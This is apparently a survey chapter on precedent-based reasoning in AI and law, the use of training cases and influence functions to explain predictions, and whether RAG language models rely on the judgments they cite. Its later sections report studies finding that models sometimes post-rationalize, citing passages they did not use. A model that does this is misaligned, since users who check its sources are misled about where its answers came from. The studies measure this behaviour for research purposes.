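
### Comparing cases issue by issue

Even the reason model forces fewer results than lawyers would expect, because a court can set a precedent aside over an unrelated difference. Bench-Capon and Atkinson show this with six real trade-secret cases, all won by the plaintiff. They take the cases in order, as if each court knew only the earlier ones in the list. They think the results of three of the later cases, *Bryce*, *Mason* and *Boeing*, should have been clear from those before them, but the reason model forces only the result in *Bryce*.

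*Mason* shows how favorable precedents can fail to force an answer. Mason's claim had two weaknesses: others could work out his recipe (F16), and he had disclosed it in negotiations (F1). In *K & G Oil Tool*, the plaintiff overcame the first weakness because its product was unique (F15). In *National Instrument Labs*, the plaintiff overcame the second because the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21). Mason had both of these strengths, but neither precedent contained both weaknesses, so the distillery can distinguish *K & G* by pointing to F1 and *National Instrument* by pointing to F16.

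If cases are compared separately on each legal issue, this way of avoiding a forced outcome no longer works. *K & G* settles whether the recipe was valuable and *National Instrument* settles whether there was a confidential relationship, so Mason must win. Comparing issue by issue also forces the outcome in *Boeing*. Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that courts work this way too. The *Mason* opinion supports them, since it cites precedents on ease of copying without comparing the rest of their facts.

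The number of precedents needed also falls sharply. Bench-Capon calculates that settling every combination of factors would take at most 32 precedents for any single question in CATO's hierarchy and fewer than 150 for the whole hierarchy, even under the result model. CATO's case base is about that size, but it leaves some combinations unsettled because many litigated disputes raise the same ones.

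Under this approach, the buyer weakens only part of the manufacturer's argument if he proves F16. Case A still settles the question of a confidential relationship in the manufacturer's favour, so she needs a further answer only on whether the design was valuable.

### Dimensions in place of factors

Horty later extended both models from factors to dimensions. The result model extends easily. A precedent forces the same outcome when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side on every dimension. If a plaintiff won after telling 100 outsiders, an otherwise identical plaintiff who told 40 must win too, but the precedent doesn't force a result for one who told 200.

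The reason model has caused more trouble. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the standard example in *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR*. It concerns whether a person who goes abroad has changed fiscal domicile, the country where he is at home for tax purposes. A court decides that a man who was away for 36 months has changed his domicile, and gives as its reason that he was away for more than 12 months. A second man was away for 18 months.

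In Horty's first version, the second court may refuse the change, for example by requiring two years, because an absence of 18 months is weaker than one of 36. The 12-month threshold then has no effect, and the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. Rigoni objects that a court which says 12 months is enough has committed later courts to accepting 18. In his version, each dimension has a switching point, where it starts to favour the other side, and after the first decision, that point can't be above 12 months. Horty later modified his model so that the reason and result models are no longer equivalent.

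Prakken argues that, in practice, people often can't say which side a value favours. It may be unclear whether 18 months is a long absence or a short one, but everyone can agree that a longer absence favours change more than a shorter one. His own model requires only this kind of comparison. He describes it as less expressive than its rivals but arguably easier to apply. The disagreement between models matters to someone who relies on a forced answer, because the same 36-month judgment settles the 18-month case under Rigoni's model but leaves it open under Horty's first one.

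Dimensions can also interact. Someone who earns most of his income abroad might need a shorter absence than someone who earns little there, and a model that compares each dimension separately cannot represent this trade-off. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, warn that the result model may force the wrong answer when dimensions depend on one another. They repeat an example in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go.

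Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023), in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, would keep dimensions out of the theory. They would use the length of the absence and the share of income to decide whether a factor such as "sufficient percentage given absence" applies, and then compare factors as before. This restores the simple comparison of lists, but it moves the hard judgment into the coding of cases, which the proof doesn't cover.

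### When the precedents conflict

The case base has been consistent so far, but courts do contradict one another. Suppose a second court faced exactly the facts of case A and found for the defendant because of the disclosure. The two decisions would then rank F4 and F1 in opposite orders. The original reason model fails here. No new decision can remove the contradiction, so the definition would force both results in every later dispute, including those unrelated to F4 or F1.

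Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* works out a remedy that Horty had suggested. In this generalised reason model, a court only has to avoid adding new inconsistencies, even if the case base already contains some.

The manufacturer still wins under this rule. To decide for the buyer, a court would have to rank F1 above F4 and F18 together. Case A implies the opposite ranking, and the contrary decision doesn't help the buyer because its plaintiff had no F18. A decision for the buyer would therefore add a new contradiction, while a decision for the manufacturer would add none. Without F18, the facts would match those of both precedents exactly, and a court could decide either way.

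Canavotto proves that a court can always find at least one permitted decision, and that the rule never requires it to decide for both sides. She also shows that the check is practical. Her shortcut compares the new decision with the stored cases instead of going through all 67 million pairs of opposing reasons that CATO's factors allow. For a case base of CATO's size, this takes fewer than 300 comparisons. In *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025) have since worked on explaining this model's results through arguments, which earlier researchers had done only for consistent case bases.

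A lawyer would first ask which courts decided the two conflicting cases, and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the order of decisions to the formal model, so that it can exclude overruled precedents and those decided *per incuriam*, or in ignorance of a binding authority. If the second court in the example sat below the court that decided case A and overlooked that decision, the conflict would disappear. Without this information, a program might give a mistaken trial decision the same weight as a supreme court ruling.

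### How often real cases force a result

Researchers have seldom measured this on court decisions. The best evidence comes from *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, in which Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray used 201 American opinions on whether police had enough suspicion to prolong a traffic stop and look for drugs. Annotators had coded each opinion for 18 factors, such as nervous behaviour or inconsistent answers. The researchers set aside a fifth of the cases at random, treated the rest as precedents, and repeated this 30 times.

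On average, about 69% of the test cases had at least one applicable precedent and no disagreement among those that applied. Models that could also decide between conflicting precedents gave an answer in about 86%. So roughly 17% of the cases had applicable precedents on both sides, and roughly 14% had none.

These figures probably make the result model look better than it is. All 18 factors favour the prosecution, so a precedent has to meet only one of the two conditions. Trade-secret law, which has factors on both sides, would probably produce far fewer forced results.

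Courts also didn't always decide as the precedents required. When all the applicable precedents agreed, the result model's predictions scored 0.84 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to both outcomes and equals 1 when every prediction is right. The mismatches arose partly from how the cases were coded. The prosecution won some cases with only the factor "vehicle contents suggest drugs" and lost others with that factor and several more. Morello and Ciabattoni found in the opinions that the factor covered a strong smell of marijuana in the cases the prosecution won, and weaker signs such as syringes in those it lost. They also attribute the mismatches to judges' different priorities and to borderline cases that the same judge might decide differently on another day.

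Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray's own method weighs each precedent by how often the other cases were decided the way it required, so one reliable precedent can outweigh two unreliable ones. The method cites an average of 2.47 precedents per decision, few enough for a person to read, but its answer is a probability and no longer a proof.

Data that don't come from courts can be much less consistent. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the result model to 5,873 records of people charged with crimes, where the outcome was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the records were consistent with the rest. A single record, of a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend, forced the same outcome for 4,969 records. Such data are a poor test of precedent, because earlier cases don't determine whether someone reoffends. When the researchers kept only age and earlier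 offences and replaced the outcomes with those of a fixed rule for judging risk, the data became fully consistent. Still, the example shows how much one unusual case can distort the results of a model that gives every precedent the same force.

### What a forced result proves

A forced result has a very short proof. For case A, the proof consists of the two lists of factors and the observations that the manufacturer has F4 and that only F1 counts against her. Both she and a program can check it. Van Woerkom and colleagues used Z3, an automated logic solver, to test whether a case base is consistent and whether it forces a given result, and applied it to a collection of almost 100,000 artificial cases.

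This largely supports premise 3, that the cited case resembles the user's own in the respects that decided it. It gives less support to premise 4, that no omitted case points more strongly the other way. Under the result model, adding cases never cancels a proof, so case A still forces a win for the manufacturer however many cases the program stores. But another case may force a win for the buyer at the same time, and the proof from case A would not reveal this. If the case base is consistent, no dispute can be forced both ways. A program could establish consistency once for all its users, but only for the cases it holds.

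Only someone who accepts the coding has to accept the proof, and under the reason model the coding includes the court's reason. The proof also doesn't predict what a judge will do, because courts may not follow the constraint in practice, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson note.

If no precedent forces the result, the theory implies only that a court could decide the manufacturer's case either way. Prakken proves that the distinctions alone can't show which side's precedent is closer to her case. Every distinction that weakens one side's precedent is a point for the other side. The distinctions that weaken a plaintiff's precedent therefore never overlap with those that weaken a defendant's, so neither set can contain the other, and somebody has to weigh them.

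### Analogies that go further

Courts also follow precedents that don't force a result a fortiori. Suppose the buyer had never signed an agreement but knew that the design was confidential (F21). Neither case A nor case C would force a win for the manufacturer, because both depend on F4. The manufacturer's lawyer would cite case A anyway, and a judge might well follow it. A theory that counts only forced results seems to leave out much of what lawyers do with precedents.

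Defenders of the theory can answer that it describes only what courts are bound to do. A judge may still follow case A by analogy, and CATO can already supply the argument, since F4 and F21 both support a confidential relationship and one can substitute for the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon go further by linking factors to the purposes of the law, such as making people respect confidences or take reasonable care of their secrets. If a precedent shows that one purpose outweighs another, the same preference can settle a new case with different factors.

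This brings the theory closer to legal practice, but it gives up the simple check. Someone has to decide that knowing a design is confidential serves the same purpose as signing an agreement, and does so well enough to outweigh the disclosure. The buyer's lawyer would argue that a signed promise is different from mere knowledge, and the manufacturer can't settle that dispute by comparing lists.

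## Training cases as precedents for a learned model

Training software feeds an outcome-prediction model thousands of decided cases and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions mostly match the courts' decisions. The trained model then uses these parameters to calculate a probability from the facts of a new dispute. It no longer needs the training cases and doesn't compare the dispute with them. If the manufacturer receives a prediction of "yes, 80%" with case A attached, a second method chose case A, and the value of the citation depends on how that method works.

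Explanations more commonly highlight words or features in the facts of the new dispute. Researchers can test a highlight by deleting the text and checking whether the prediction changes, but a highlight that passes may still be a poor legal reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied two highlighting techniques to predictions about the European Court of Human Rights. The highlights scored well on faithfulness, meaning that the predictions depended on them, but differed substantially from legal experts' reasons. An explanation by example instead presents a whole past case and its outcome. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) argue that this gives context that a list of features lacks and helps explain why a case came out one way rather than the other.

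### Nearest neighbours and twin systems

The simplest method is to find the training cases most like the new one. Software turns each case into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the lists and returns the few cases closest to the new one, called its nearest neighbours. In a twin system, as Prakken and Ratsma describe it, a neural network makes the prediction, and a case-based program working from the same data supplies cases to justify it. The designers take feature weights from the network, so that features with a large effect on the prediction also have a large effect on the distance.

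The weights link the two programs only loosely, because a network can combine features in ways that no single set of weights captures, and the nearest case may have had little effect on the network's parameters. Ordinary distance also does not reflect which side a difference favours. For example, the manufacturer's identical product (F18) makes her dispute less similar to case A, although it strengthens her claim.

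HYPO-style comparison takes account of direction, but it settles fewer cases. *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) describes a student's experiment with 15,843 cases on fitness to drive from the Dutch driving-licence office, which had ruled out machine learning as neither transparent nor explainable. With 80% of the cases as precedents, plain similarity predicted 92% of the rest correctly. A fortiori reasoning needed a fallback for cases in which the precedents allowed either answer or forced both. It predicted 70% correctly when the fallback was "fit", 64% when it was "unfit" and 91% when it was the decision in the most similar case. These figures imply that the precedents settled between about a third and a half of the test cases. In the 91% version, similarity decided the others, and similarity alone gives no reason why anyone had to follow the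 most similar case.

Retrieved cases can also take part in the prediction itself. Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction*, did this for the European Court of Human Rights. One version of their model blends two estimates:

p = λ · p(network) + (1 − λ) · p(neighbours)

The second estimate comes from the outcomes of the nearest past cases, with closer cases counting more, and λ sets how much weight each estimate gets. Here a retrieved case does affect the answer, at least through the second estimate. The hardest task was to separate breaches the court found from breaches that applicants alleged but the court rejected. On that task, the F1 score, out of 100, rose from 62.0 for the network alone to 65.1 for the blend, and to 67.8 for a version that learned to use retrieved cases during training.

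However, Santosh and colleagues trained the retriever to treat two cases as similar when the applicants had alleged breaches of the same articles, and they acknowledge that such cases may be only weakly relevant to each other. For example, two applicants may both complain of an unfair trial, one because she had no interpreter and the other because the trial took nine years. The model also receives only the facts and outcomes of the retrieved cases, without the court's reasoning, so it has no basis for working out a holding.

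### Arguing for a prediction in HYPO's style

Prakken and Ratsma replace distance with the kind of argument that HYPO and CATO produce. They treat each row of training data as a precedent and the model's prediction as an outcome that one side must defend. The method needs the training data, the prediction and a record of which side each feature favours, but it doesn't need access to the inside of the model, which a company may keep secret.

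Their running example again concerns trade secrets. A model predicts that the plaintiff will win a case in which the defendant bribed her employee (F2) and she took security measures (F6), but the product could be reverse-engineered to learn the secret (F16) and she had told outsiders about it (F10). The plaintiff won case D, in which the defendant had used deception (F26) instead of bribery, and the information was available elsewhere (F24) instead of through reverse engineering. The defendant won case E, in which he had bribed an employee but the plaintiff had taken no security measures.

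| Side | Move | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the prediction | Cite a precedent with the predicted outcome and as few relevant differences as possible | The plaintiff won case D |
| Attacks it | Point to a strength that the new case lacks | No deception (F26) |
| Attacks it | Point to a new weakness | Reverse engineering (F16) |
| Attacks it | Cite a counterexample | The defendant won case E |
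| Defends it | Substitute a similar factor | Bribery (F2) for deception, F16 for F24 |
| Defends it | Cancel a difference with a factor on the other side | Bribery outweighs reverse engineering |
| Defends it | Show that the altered precedent has no relevant differences left | Case D now has the same factors as the new case |

The dialogue shows a user that case D settles the matter only if she accepts that bribing an employee is as bad as deceiving the plaintiff, and that a secret others can work out is no weaker than one they can get elsewhere. The basic method includes no reasons for either assumption, though designers could add some from CATO's factor hierarchy. It also goes directly from the cases to the outcome, which limits how deep an explanation can go. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) therefore extends the underlying theory to include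 intermediate legal questions.

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the side defending a prediction can always win if there is at least one citable precedent, meaning one that has the predicted outcome and shares a factor favouring it. The proof works because a substitution may be empty, in which case it merely asserts that the difference doesn't matter. Wrong predictions can therefore be defended too, and the user has to judge each defence by its assumptions.

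### Results on datasets

Prakken and Ratsma tried the method on three public datasets, none of them legal. The data described customers who stayed with or left a telecoms company, mushrooms that were edible or poisonous, and applicants to a master's programme. For 91.5% of the customers, 92% of the applicants and 99.8% of the mushrooms, the method needed no assumptions, because some precedent with the same outcome had no relevant differences. The choice of precedent was often arbitrary, because customers had about 77 equally good precedents on average and the method had no way to choose among them.

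Someone who wants to check advice should care most about wrong predictions. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers on two of the datasets and counted how often a prediction had a precedent with no relevant differences.

| Dataset | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 95.1% | 68.8% |
| Customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In the customer data, a precedent that nobody could distinguish was almost no evidence that the prediction was right. A user who checked premise 3, that the cited case resembles her own in the respects that decided it, would have accepted nearly every wrong prediction along with the right ones. Fewer than half of the customer records were consistent with the rest, so the data often contained a perfect precedent for either answer. Inconsistency was a useful warning, since the best classifier scored 0.89 on consistent records and 0.72 on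 inconsistent ones.

Some of this inconsistency arose because the researchers decided which outcome each feature favours by looking at each feature's correlation with the outcome separately. Van Woerkom and colleagues compared this method with logistic regression, which estimates all the features' effects together. With logistic regression, the share of consistent customer records rose from 59% to 96%. Their starting figure is higher because they had removed duplicate records. The choice of method, which no user would see, determined whether about 2,500 records conflicted with others.

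Some features favour different sides in different cases. Van Woerkom and colleagues also used artificial data about a benefit for people visiting a spouse in hospital, where a short distance helps the claim if the spouse is an in-patient and a long distance helps if the spouse is an out-patient. In a four-feature version, a single refused claim forced a refusal in every possible case. When the researchers dropped distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusted the rule to match, the data became fully consistent. Data generated from a formal version of Dutch tort law were 98.6% consistent without such changes. Training cases can therefore behave like precedents when a stable rule produced their outcomes and each feature always favours the same side.

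### What an influence function estimates

A retrieved case may fit the new dispute perfectly without having affected the model. The direct way to measure its effect is to delete it, train the model again and see how the prediction changes. Valvoda and Cotterell had more than 8,000 training cases, so they would have needed more than 8,000 training runs. The influence function avoids this. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as a classical tool from statistics that estimates what happens when a training example gets very slightly more weight. For a training case z and a new case z′, the score is

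influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on a case. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how much the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the final parameters, and so how quickly that loss would rise if the parameters moved away from those values.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇ℓ(z) measures how the loss on the training case changes with the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts this into a change in the parameters. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(z′) gives the resulting change in the loss on the new case. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters towards a lower loss. A negative score means that more weight on z would reduce the loss on z′, so z supports the outcome recorded for z′. No court has decided the manufacturer's case, so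 software would have to use the predicted outcome in place of a recorded one.

The derivation assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, where the surface curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the common fixes change what the score measures. Even exact retraining is an imperfect standard, because its result varies with the randomness of training and it can miss the effect of groups of cases. If ten nearly identical cases taught the model that a non-disclosure agreement protects a secret, deleting any one may not change the prediction, even though together they explain it.

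*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that the score depends only on the final model and ignores the order of training. The score therefore can't separate a document's contribution during pretraining on general text from its contribution during later training on a specific task.

### The test on human rights cases

Valvoda and Cotterell used influence functions to find out whether models that predict human rights judgments rely on the same precedents as judges. They trained four models, using each of two designs with both BERT and LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text. The simple design predicted only whether the court found a breach of each article. The joint design also distinguished claims the court rejected from articles nobody had invoked.

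The researchers compared the influence scores with a narrow list of precedents that judges had cited and a broad list of earlier cases in which applicants had claimed breaches of the same articles. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.18 for the broad list, and no model exceeded 0.013 for the narrow one.

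The second figure, 0.013, shows weak agreement, but the highest value it could reach is about 0.1, not 1. The broad list implies at least 643,377 pairs of an earlier and a later case, and the most common type of citation accounts for only 2,012 of them, or about one in 320. When a yes-or-no label is that rare, the correlation is limited to about 0.1 even if every cited case is at the top of the ranking.

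Better prediction did not bring better agreement. The last column combines all types of precedent.

| Design | Language model | Prediction score (F1) | Correlation with precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 |
| Simple | LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 |
| Joint | BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 |
| Joint | LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 |

The most accurate model agreed with precedent about half as well as the second most accurate. The models did worst on distinguished precedents, which had a different outcome from the later case. Correlations with these precedents were slightly negative for the simple models and at most 0.02 for the joint models.

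The models might have been relying on precedents that supported their mistaken predictions. Valvoda and Cotterell tested this by re-sorting the precedents by the outcome each model had predicted. The overall correlations fell to 0.032 or less, so this explanation failed. Valvoda and Cotterell also doubt that more data would help, because the simple model did worse on distinguished precedents for the articles with the most training cases. That comparison is suggestive at best, since the articles also differ in many other ways.

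Low agreement doesn't prove that the models reasoned badly. Santosh and colleagues chose not to measure relevance by judges' citations, because a judge may cite a case out of familiarity and cannot cite every relevant one. The influence scores may also be wrong, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the models. Whatever the cause, a lawyer could not have used the most influential training cases as a list of authorities.

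The experiment used BERT, which is tiny by current standards, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model, so 0.18 is not a measurement of today's systems. Valvoda and Cotterell suggested making retrieval of precedents part of the model, and Santosh and colleagues built such a model in the same year. They evaluated it on outcomes and on shared allegations, but did not test whether it used precedents as judges do.

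### Tracing a language model's output to its training data

Researchers have since applied influence functions to language models that write text. In the most careful test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the fact or construction, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether those sentences were among the ten with the highest influence scores.

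For grammar, the best methods filled up to 86% of the top ten with the right sentences for one construction, but only 30% for another. Facts were harder, and sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, never made up more than 35% of the top ten. In one analysis of models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half and 19% mentioned both.

These models were small, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite similar difficulties with larger ones. In a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Another study found that ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated the fact. The documents that support a statement are evidently not always the ones that most influence the model.

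None of these studies covers case law. If legal statements behave like other facts, tracing the claim that case A protects secrets disclosed under an agreement might return training documents that mention case A or agreements but don't state the holding. Documents that software gives the model when the user asks her question need different tests, because supplying them this way doesn't change the model's parameters.

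### Influence and authority

A precedent binds a later court because of its holding and the rank of the court that decided it. A training case instead changes a model's parameters slightly, along with thousands of other cases, and a trial judge's mistake can change them as much as a supreme court ruling. If a higher court overrules a training case, the parameters stay the same until somebody retrains the model. A judge who departs from a precedent is expected to name a difference that justifies it, whereas a model's prediction can go against a training case simply because the other cases had a stronger combined effect in the opposite direction.

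Prakken describes "authoritativeness", a measure that Joeri Peters and colleagues developed for inconsistent data. Of the cases whose outcome a precedent would force, it is the share that actually had that outcome. This is a sensible way to choose among conflicting examples, but it measures agreement within the data and doesn't account for which court decided a case.

The comparison with precedent works better as a standard for judging a model's output. When the training data are consistent and force a win for the manufacturer, a prediction that she will lose is suspect, and software can show her the case that conflicts with it. This check doesn't depend on how the model made its prediction.

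The comparison does not explain how the model reached its answer. A twin system could cite case A even if engineers had left it out of the network's training data. Prakken and Ratsma's dialogue depends only on the new facts, the prediction and the stored cases, so it gives the same explanation for any two models that make the same prediction. One model might predict "yes" for the manufacturer because of her agreement and another because of her home town, and the software would cite case A for both.

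### Justifying a prediction without describing the process

Prakken and Ratsma accept this. They write that an explanation can "fully deviate from the way the prediction model works", and they offer it as a justification under stated assumptions, which a user can criticise. Legal practice gives this position some support, since appeal courts review a judge's stated reasons rather than how the judge reached them.

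But this defence requires dropping premise 1, that the answer depended on the cited case. If a higher court has overruled case A, the software can cite another precedent that fits equally well without changing its 80% prediction. The manufacturer also cannot use the citation to find out whether the model relied on something improper.

If a judge writes that an agreement outweighs a disclosure, an appeal court can reverse the decision when that reason fails, and lawyers can hold later courts to the same reason. A justification that software adds after a prediction does not limit the model's next prediction in this way.

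Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explanations added to opaque ones. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested an interpretable method that makes predictions through an argument between past cases. The argument starts from a default outcome. More specific cases then attack less specific ones that had the opposite outcome, and the prediction depends on whether the default survives. On records of reoffending, the method was right 66.3% of the time, against 67.5% for a decision tree, a standard model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. On the artificial hospital-benefit data, the method was right 99.5% of the time and the decision tree 99.6%.

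In such a system the cited cases determine the answer, as in HYPO, and the system is almost as accurate as a decision tree. But the method needs each case as a row of features, and the manufacturer would bring an account of events, a contract and a set of drawings.

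## Whether a language model relied on the cases it cites

A language model can read the manufacturer's story, her contract and a written description of her design without anyone first coding them as factors. It can also read retrieved judgments when she asks her question. Researchers can remove or alter one of those judgments and ask the same question again, so premise 1, that the answer depended on the cited case, is easier to test than it was for training cases.

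### How citations get into an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a large collection of passages for perhaps five or ten that resemble the question, numbers them and passes them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the instructions ask for citations, the model predicts the passage numbers in the same way, so the process doesn't guarantee that a number identifies the passage that supplied the sentence.

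Some systems add citations after the model has written its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two such designs. In one, the model answers from memory and software then looks for documents that support the answer. In the other, the model reads retrieved documents before it answers, but the citations come from a separate, later search. Neither kind of citation can show where the answer came from, because the answer was complete before the search for support began.

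A model that writes its citations along with its answer is more likely to cite what it used, but this isn't guaranteed. Command R+, a Cohere model built for answering from documents, first predicts which documents are relevant and which of them to cite. It then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes the answer again with citations.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the sentence it is attached to, and faithful if the model used the document in producing that sentence. Suppose a system tells the manufacturer that a non-disclosure agreement protects a design shown to a buyer in negotiations, and cites a judgment. The citation could be both correct and faithful, only correct, only faithful, or neither.

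| | The model used the judgment | The model did not use the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **The judgment supports the sentence** | The model took the rule from the text of case A and cites case A | The model had picked up the rule in training and cites case A because it agrees |
| **The judgment does not support the sentence** | The model misread a judgment in which the plaintiff lost because her agreement had expired | The model had picked up the rule in training and cites a judgment that mentions such agreements only in passing |

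Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that seems to fit. Their definition of a faithful citation is stricter than the table's, since it also requires the citation to be correct. Other researchers use "citation faithfulness" to mean correctness, that is, whether the document supports the sentence, so two papers that report citation faithfulness may have tested different things.

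In both situations in the top row of the table, the manufacturer sees the same sentence and citation. She could read all of case A and still not know which had happened.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised an experiment that can tell a little more. Applied to the manufacturer's question, it would work like this:

1. The model receives five passages and writes its sentence about non-disclosure agreements, citing case A.
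2. The tester copies a few words from that sentence, such as "design shown to a buyer", and pastes them at the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite, say one about a late delivery. Case A stays where it was.
3. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.
4. The tester checks whether the sentence now cites the late-delivery case.

The late-delivery case still has nothing to do with trade secrets, so a citation that moves there has followed the wording.

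The test used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, with real questions that people had typed into a search engine and passages from Wikipedia. When the researchers planted the words in a passage from an unrelated document, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages the answer had already cited for something else, and 57% for passages the model had classified as relevant but not cited.

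The paper summarises this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. That figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited in the set-up with the highest rate, counting only answers that repeated the original words, which happened 63–70% of the time. If the other answers are counted as cases where the model did not cite the altered passage, the share falls to between 36% and 40%. None of these numbers is the share of citations that would be unfaithful in ordinary use.

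### Adding a control

A passage might attract a citation even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the test with a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

effect = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | no words planted).

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. In one example, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

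The control makes a large difference to one version of the test and none to another. The table shows the range across the four datasets.

| Where the words go | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer did not cite | 2.9–14.8% | 0% | +2.9 to +14.8 |
| A passage from a different question | 2.2–10.8% | 0–0.9% | +2.1 to +10.8 |
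| A passage already cited for another sentence | 79–90% | 100% | −21 to −10 |

For uncited passages, the control rate has to be zero, because deleting the planted words restores the original input, the model reproduces its original answer, and the tester chose the passage because that answer didn't cite it. In the last row, the tester chose passages that the answer already cited somewhere, so the model cites every one of them without any planting, and the rate of 79–90% doesn't show widespread post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan then counted only citations attached to the sentence the planted words came from, and found that planting had an effect on these passages too, of between 10.6 and 19.7 points.

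Khan and Bhuyan's main rates are far below 57%, and only part of the gap comes from Wallat and colleagues leaving out answers that didn't repeat the original words. The citation format is probably another reason. Command R+ could put several citations on one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The two studies also used different models.

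### Training for correct answers

Developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer matches a known correct one. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, to see whether improvements in their answers had also made their citations more faithful. The table shows how often a citation moved to a previously uncited passage.

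| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

No agent improved by a statistically significant amount, and the only significant change was that R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement would be expected, because none of the rewards depended on whether a citation pointed to the right passage. The study could have detected a change of about 7 points but might have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own, and Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to as many as 52% of the questions in one dataset.

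RAGTruth uses web text, while the other three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether RAGTruth's much lower rates come from this difference or from its longer answers. Either way, the rates depend heavily on the material, so we can't assume that 14% or 3% would hold for court judgments.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another explanation for a moved citation. Once the tester has planted the words, the passage does contain them, so a model told to answer only from the passages might be following its instructions. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then put the wrong number after it.

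Even on the generous reading, the citation depended on a few words, regardless of what the rest of the passage was about. That would be a serious weakness with judgments, because judges often restate the losing side's argument before rejecting it. A judgment can therefore contain the exact words of a legal claim that the judge rejected.

### What happens inside the model

The planting test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the decision to cite inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, each with one document. After writing "Kampala", the model can either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. They ran each question twice, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an irrelevant document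 of the same structure.

The researchers then used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads and writes. They copied some activations from one run into the other and measured how much the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop changed. If copying an activation from the relevant run makes the model cite in the irrelevant run, that activation contributes to the decision to cite.

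The process appears to start with matching names. An early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the mark over to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. Later layers add further checks. The citing behaviour is easy to disrupt, and disturbing a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of it.

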